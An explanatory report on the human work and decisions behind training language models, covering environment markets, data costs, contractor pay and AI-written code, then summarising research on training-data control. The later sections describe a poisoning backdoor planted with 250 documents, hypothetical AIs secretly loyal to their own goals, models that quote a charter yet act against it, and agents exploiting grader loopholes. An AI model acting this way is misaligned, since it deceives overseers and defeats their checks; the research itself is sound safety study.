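Many office tasks have no single correct answer. To train agents on them, developers buy or build reinforcement-learning environments. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI, describe an environment as the set of actions a model can take and the surroundings it acts in, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task adds an instruction, such as making a table of revenue by region, and a grader that scores the result. The grader may be a program, or a language model that follows a marking scheme.

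Specialist start-ups, older labelling companies and the AI developers themselves all make environments. Building the software takes engineers, while good tasks need someone who knows the job. The task writer also has to get several things right:

- The difficulty. If the model always fails or always succeeds, it learns nothing. Some buyers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and may drop a task once the model passes 70% of the time.
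- Whether the task can be done at all. If the model never succeeds, a second expert may have to solve the task without seeing the answer.
- Loopholes. A model asked to fix a bug may look through the project's later history and copy the real fix. Closing such gaps takes many rounds of testing.

The founder of one environment company said that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. One worry is that contractors have a chatbot do the work.

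Barber and Denain's figures for the price of tasks and environments, with Huxiu's for records of people using software in China, are:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Record of one user's actions in an app | 1,000–3,000 yuan ($150–$440) |
| Complete record of a piece of office work | about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) |
| One task with its grader | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
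| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. Huxiu reports that developers have become more careful customers, testing whether a dataset improves a model and blacklisting suppliers whose data is poor.

### What developers spend on human data

The accounts of Mercor, an American company that recruits experts for AI developers, give the clearest view of the market. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from companies that build large models, according to a financial document obtained by The Information (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). About two-thirds of the revenue, or $410 million, went to contractors. If they earned $50 an hour on average, they worked about 8 million hours, as much as about 8,000 people would work full-time in six months.

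Investors expect this spending to grow. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor, which supplies human expertise, was valued at $20 billion in November 2026. Mercor also spends three times as much on running AI models as on its own employees' salaries.

*A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, estimates that AI developers together pay outside suppliers roughly $7 billion a year, not counting work by their own staff. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American labelling companies, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million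 tasks.

Anthropic's accounts set an upper limit on what it spent in 2025. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) gives total operating expenses of $12.65 billion, of which $7.33 billion went on computing and infrastructure. The total also includes the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* notes. That leaves:

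$12.65 billion − $7.33 billion − $1.5 billion = $3.82 billion

This money had to cover human data, salaries, marketing and everything else, so Anthropic must have spent much less than half as much on human data as on computing.

### Does human data cost more than compute?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (2025), Zhu and Kang compared the combined 2024 revenue of the main labelling companies, including Scale AI's $870 million, with the cost of the final training runs of six models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The labelling revenue was about 3.1 times as high.

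The revenue and the computing cost in this comparison differ in scope. The revenue came from all the labelling companies' customers, who bought data for experiments as well as for finished models. The computing cost covers only the final runs of six models. Epoch AI estimates that final runs used 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If the same share applied to the developers of all six models, counting the rest of their research compute would reduce the ratio from 3.1 to about 0.3.

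Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the rise in labelling costs largely to Mercor's rapid growth and do not expect it to continue. The 88-fold figure cannot describe the whole market, because it would make total revenue in 2023 smaller than Scale AI's alone.

The two case studies depend on an assumed price of $100 per example. MiniMax spent about $500,000 on computation to train its M1 model with reinforcement learning, using 140,000 examples. At $100 each, the examples would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computation. The data would still cost more than the computation at any price above $3.57 per example. But MiniMax took many problems from existing contests and generated logic puzzles with software, rather than paying people to write every example. The $500,000 also excludes the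 cost of pretraining the base model.

The second case, SkyRL-SQL, is more convincing because it used only 600 examples and $360 of computation. Even at $1 per example, human data would cost $600, more than the computation. Human work would also cost more than computation for InstructGPT. Its later training took about 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost about $12,000 on H100s at the October 2026 price, while the contractors' estimated 8,750 hours would cost $175,000 at $20 an hour.

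Frontier developers now use far more computation per example. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, which builds environments, that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of computation per task. The task itself usually costs less, between $200 and $2,000, though rare ones cost $20,000. Developers who spend that much on computation for each task have good reason to pay for better tasks, so task prices may well rise.

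The comparison is similar for 2026. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend $19 billion on research compute that year. Tom's Hardware estimates Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use at no less than $5.93 billion in six months, or about $12 billion a year. The two companies would then spend about $31 billion, more than four times the $7 billion that all developers are estimated to pay for outside data. If 9.6% to 22.6% of the $31 billion went to final training runs, those runs would cost $3 billion to $7 billion.

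Human data may therefore cost about as much as the final training runs, with which Zhu and Kang compare it, but it costs much less than all the computation a developer needs for its research.

### Pay and conditions

Pay for this work varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026. In January 2023, TIME reported that workers in Kenya had taken home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labelled text to build a safety filter. The workers' employer, the outsourcing company Sama, received $12.50 an hour. All four workers TIME interviewed said the job had harmed their mental health.

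Advertised rates are a misleading guide to what people earn, because the work is irregular. Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), which draws on reporting by Business Insider, states that Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day in total, or about $50 each. Some experts earned up to $100 an hour, so many of the others must have worked very little or for much lower pay.

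More than 60 data labellers around the world told Business Insider that the work could bring in thousands of dollars a month but was often monotonous and chaotic, and sometimes emotionally draining. A 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and TechEquity, a non-profit, found median pay of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. People with complaints may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, so typical pay could be somewhat higher.

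Contractors also depend on a few large customers. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子. Huxiu reports that the breach exposed four terabytes of data and led to a class-action lawsuit. When a customer leaves, contractors on its projects can lose their income through no fault of their own.

### The engineers, and how much of their work AI does

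The InstructGPT paper has 20 authors, compared with 284 listed contributors for GPT-4. Staff are still a large expense for developers, but AI now does much of the work engineers used to do.

Anthropic states in its stock market filing that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions in September.

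Together, these figures imply that Claude's share is probably well above 90%. If it were exactly 90% of the code, the remaining 10% would still be 4.5 times what an engineer contributed in 2024, far more than people are likely to have written themselves. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for people to be writing as much as before. The two figures may also measure different things, since one is based on the number of contributions and the other on the volume of code.

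More code does not mean proportionally faster progress, because models can write long programs for tasks that need short ones, and experiments still have to wait for chips. Anthropic's description of the change is more informative than the 45-fold figure. The company says Claude also runs experiments, generates and processes training data, and automates tests of new models, while engineers spend more time directing and reviewing its work.

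In April 2026, the company's own use of Claude was worth more than its monthly personnel expenses for the first time, excluding equity pay and valuing usage at customer prices. Those prices are well above cost. By Tom's Hardware's figures, serving customers cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of the year, so the computation behind this usage probably cost much less than the staff did in April. But usage was growing quickly, and its value rose more than 250-fold between January and September.

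An engineer who reviewed all this code would have to read in one day what an engineer in 2024 wrote in nine working weeks. Anthropic has Claude review code as well as write it, which saves engineers time but makes them rely on one model to catch another's mistakes.

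## Judging the claim that large models need little human input

Since pretraining works without labels, it is tempting to conclude that large models need little human input. That can mean three different things:

- People supply few labels.
- People do little work.
- People decide little about what the model learns.

A model can need a lot of one kind of human input and little of another. Reddit users wrote a lot of text that models learn from, but had no say in how developers used it. The people who wrote the principles for Anthropic's Constitutional AI did little work but had a lot of influence on the model.

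### Few labels, but a lot of work

The claim that large models need few human labels is true of pretraining. Developers use some labels to train filters, but very few compared with the trillions of tokens that the filters sort.

The claim that large models need little human work is false. Typing out a large training set would take one person hundreds of thousands of years, although writing the text doesn't count as labelling.

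The claim is more reasonable if it means that each new model needs little extra human work. This is largely true of pretraining, because a developer can download an existing dataset of web pages, but not of post-training, for which Mercor alone paid contractors about $410 million in half a year.

### Models as a product of human culture

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) think the human contribution is the most important fact about large models. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, an essay in *Science*, they compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what others know. A market price, for example, condenses scattered knowledge into one number. A manufacturer who sees the price of copper rise can use less of it without knowing which mine has closed.

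In their view, a large model similarly holds an incomplete summary of what people have written, which users can recombine in new ways. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues give more credit to libraries, the web and these workers than to the training algorithms, which they call relatively simple.

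Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, writes on a personal site (CRS, 2025) that language models are more like a new form of information retrieval than like minds. A later paper, *AI as Social Technology*, calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

The evidence on training data strongly supports Farrell and colleagues' account of where the models' abilities come from, but it does not settle whether a model can be an agent. People are agents even though they too learn most of what they know from others, as the essay stresses. Farrell and colleagues answer that people can also test their beliefs against the world, revise them and set new goals, and that AI systems were still very far from doing so.

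That answer was stronger in March 2025 than it is now. Models such as R1-Zero learn by trial and error as well as from text, and OpenAI's models have since produced important new results in mathematics. These systems now do more than summarize existing writing, although people still chose the problems and built the tools that check the answers.

### Models as grown, not designed

*An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed" and emphasises how little its developers determine. Training repeats a simple step using an enormous amount of computation, and the result is too complex for anyone to describe fully. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain. Pachocki calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

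Pachocki argues that because this process differs so much from the one that produced human intelligence, developers cannot assume a model will follow human principles or apply them to new situations as a person would.

This argument is about what people decide, not how much work they do. A dog breeder spends years choosing parents and raising puppies but does not design the dogs' nervous systems. Similarly, engineers choose the data, the network and the scoring, but not what each parameter does.

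Pachocki and Farrell's group could therefore both be right about how models are made, because a model can learn nearly everything from human writing and still work in ways its developers can't explain. They disagree mainly about what to worry about. Farrell and colleagues think talk of superintelligent agents distracts from questions such as who profits when a model uses other people's writing. Pachocki wants AI companies to slow down until they can agree on safety standards.

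### AI-made data and AI researchers

Others expect AI to take over more of the human work. Pachocki expects AI systems to increasingly drive their own development, and OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher.

AI agents now produce some training tasks. Z.ai needed more practice environments for its GLM-5.3 model than its developers could build, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it had AI agents build environments and, for some tasks, the scoring. A separate grader agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the model's attempts. Z.ai used the grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. The method replaces a lot of human work, but it requires a known correct solution to test each grader.

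People remain more involved in research. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the work researchers handed to the agents. OpenAI says that people still set its priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

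On this evidence, AI is taking over the work faster than the decisions. If that continues, a few people will make choices that affect far more work than before. Those choices will matter less if people approve results they no longer have the time or knowledge to check. Pachocki describes keeping people involved as the core challenge of automating AI research.

### What 250 planted documents can do

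Nobody reads most of a model's training data, so an outsider could put documents on the web that teach the model something its developer never intended.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many planted documents it takes to make a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appears but behave normally otherwise. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents.

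The largest models trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so one might expect them to need many more planted documents. They did not. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were too few. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, so no one has shown that the same number would be enough for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If it were, the planted text would make up one token in 36 million.

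Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The rarity of the phrase probably helps too, because no ordinary text contradicts the planted documents. Documents planted to change a model's answers about a common subject would have to compete with everything else written about it.

Gibberish is also fairly harmless, and the team chose it because it is easy to measure during pretraining. More complicated behaviour might take more documents to produce. In a related experiment, where the phrase made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

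The study shows that developers do not fully control what their models learn. It is weaker evidence that people have little influence over what models learn, because someone other than the developer decided what the planted documents would teach.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers can also control what a model knows through its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tried to train models without knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. They tested this with published questions on related but harmless topics. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

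The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist. Another language model had compiled the list from about 24,000 documents on the subject.
2. If a document contained at least two of the terms, a small classifier judged whether to remove it. The classifier had learned from about 198,000 examples, which experts or a language model had labelled.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the final stage. The two-stage filter took about a day and a half to run on 80 H100s, or 2,880 chip-hours. That would cost about $7,900 at the October 2026 price, and it was less than 1% of the computation used for training.

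The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, without seeing a list of options. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. When it then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, they still resisted after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps, probably because post-training tends to suppress knowledge that remains in the parameters, whereas a filtered model never learned it.

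The filtered models could still answer questions when the researchers put the relevant passage in the prompt, so a model that can search the web might find the information that filtering removed. An additional safeguard in post-training helped with this, but none of the defences withstood retraining combined with passages in the prompt. The tests also measured only factual knowledge, which is just part of what a dangerous project would require.

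O'Brien and colleagues also mixed deliberately false biology documents into the training data, expecting this to make the models even harder to retrain. The documents brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the test scores of models trained on filtered data. The team suspects that the documents helped the models guess by making them more familiar with the subject.

Moonshot has used filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters. The model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model failed about twice as often as the unfiltered version but still did better than its predecessor.

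This is a weaker test of filtering than the biology experiment. News.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* explains that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot removed the material from the reinforcement-learning tasks and from midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more carefully chosen text, as The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports. So the model may already have learned about hacking during Kimi K3's pretraining. Moonshot also kept general programming skills, many of which are useful for hacking.

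Filtering seems to work best for knowledge that comes from a small, recognisable set of documents. The claim that people decide little about what a model learns is wrong for such subjects. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works less well on general tendencies, because a model doesn't need precise facts to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. They cite studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke.

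### Adding texts about how AI behaves

Training data contain many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model picks up behaviour from such texts. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on web text that differed only in its content about AI.

To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions with the help of a language model. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning that it goes against what the developers intend. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the new model faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

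For 2,671 of the questions, language models wrote thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations. Some base models were trained on documents in which the AI behaved well, and others on documents in which it behaved badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. The other questions had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect would spread. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

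| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, which fits the idea that filtering works better for facts than for tendencies. Adding examples also took little human writing, since models wrote them and people mainly decided which behaviour they would show.

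The difference lasted through post-training. With a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the one trained on ordinary text did so 34% of the time. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training, with about a tenth as many tokens, worked nearly as well after post-training (15.2% misaligned choices, compared with 13.2%), so developers may not need to start early. The added documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

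After post-training, the model with added documents about badly behaved AI unexpectedly made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, so a model does not simply become more like the documents it is trained on. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task, which these models were too small to attempt. Their post-training did not include reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined the same question. According to a later review of the research, the effects tended to disappear after training in reasoning and brought no clear improvement in more realistic tests.

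### When later training overrides the texts

Added documents can also influence what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which also describes OpenAI's results, Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested how robust this effect is. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models were trained on documents about AI dispatchers that follow a charter requiring them to share work fairly and ignore cost, and others on documents about dispatchers that always choose the cheapest crews. The largest model had about 110 billion parameters and was trained on 190 million tokens of this material.

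The team then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest cost led to the same choice, so the examples taught the task but not which motive was right. When the two motives later conflicted, the model trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one trained on text about low costs chose the cheapest crews 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the low-cost model chose the cheapest crews 46% of the time. In smaller models too, the mix of fine-tuning examples mattered more than large changes in the number of documents.

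The documents also had limited success in teaching rules that fine-tuning left out. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on the documents raised the largest model's success rate on the other two clauses from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's rate from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed an AI applying those two clauses. This is a serious limit because developers hope such documents will cover situations for which they cannot provide examples.

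Baines and colleagues used an artificial task and mostly did one training run per condition, and AI companies may have better methods. But their result is consistent with Pachocki's warning that training a model hard enough to reach difficult goals can teach it to adapt its good intentions to those goals. The result doesn't necessarily contradict Tice and colleagues, whose post-training mostly dealt with other kinds of safety and so put little pressure on the models to unlearn what they had learned from text.

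Developers therefore have less control over behaviour than over knowledge. Pretraining data can make a tendency more likely, but a small amount of later training can reverse it, and the change may be hard to notice. After the 164 examples, the charter model still endorsed the charter in ordinary conversation about as often as before. Some models trained with reinforcement learning quoted the charter in their reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew.
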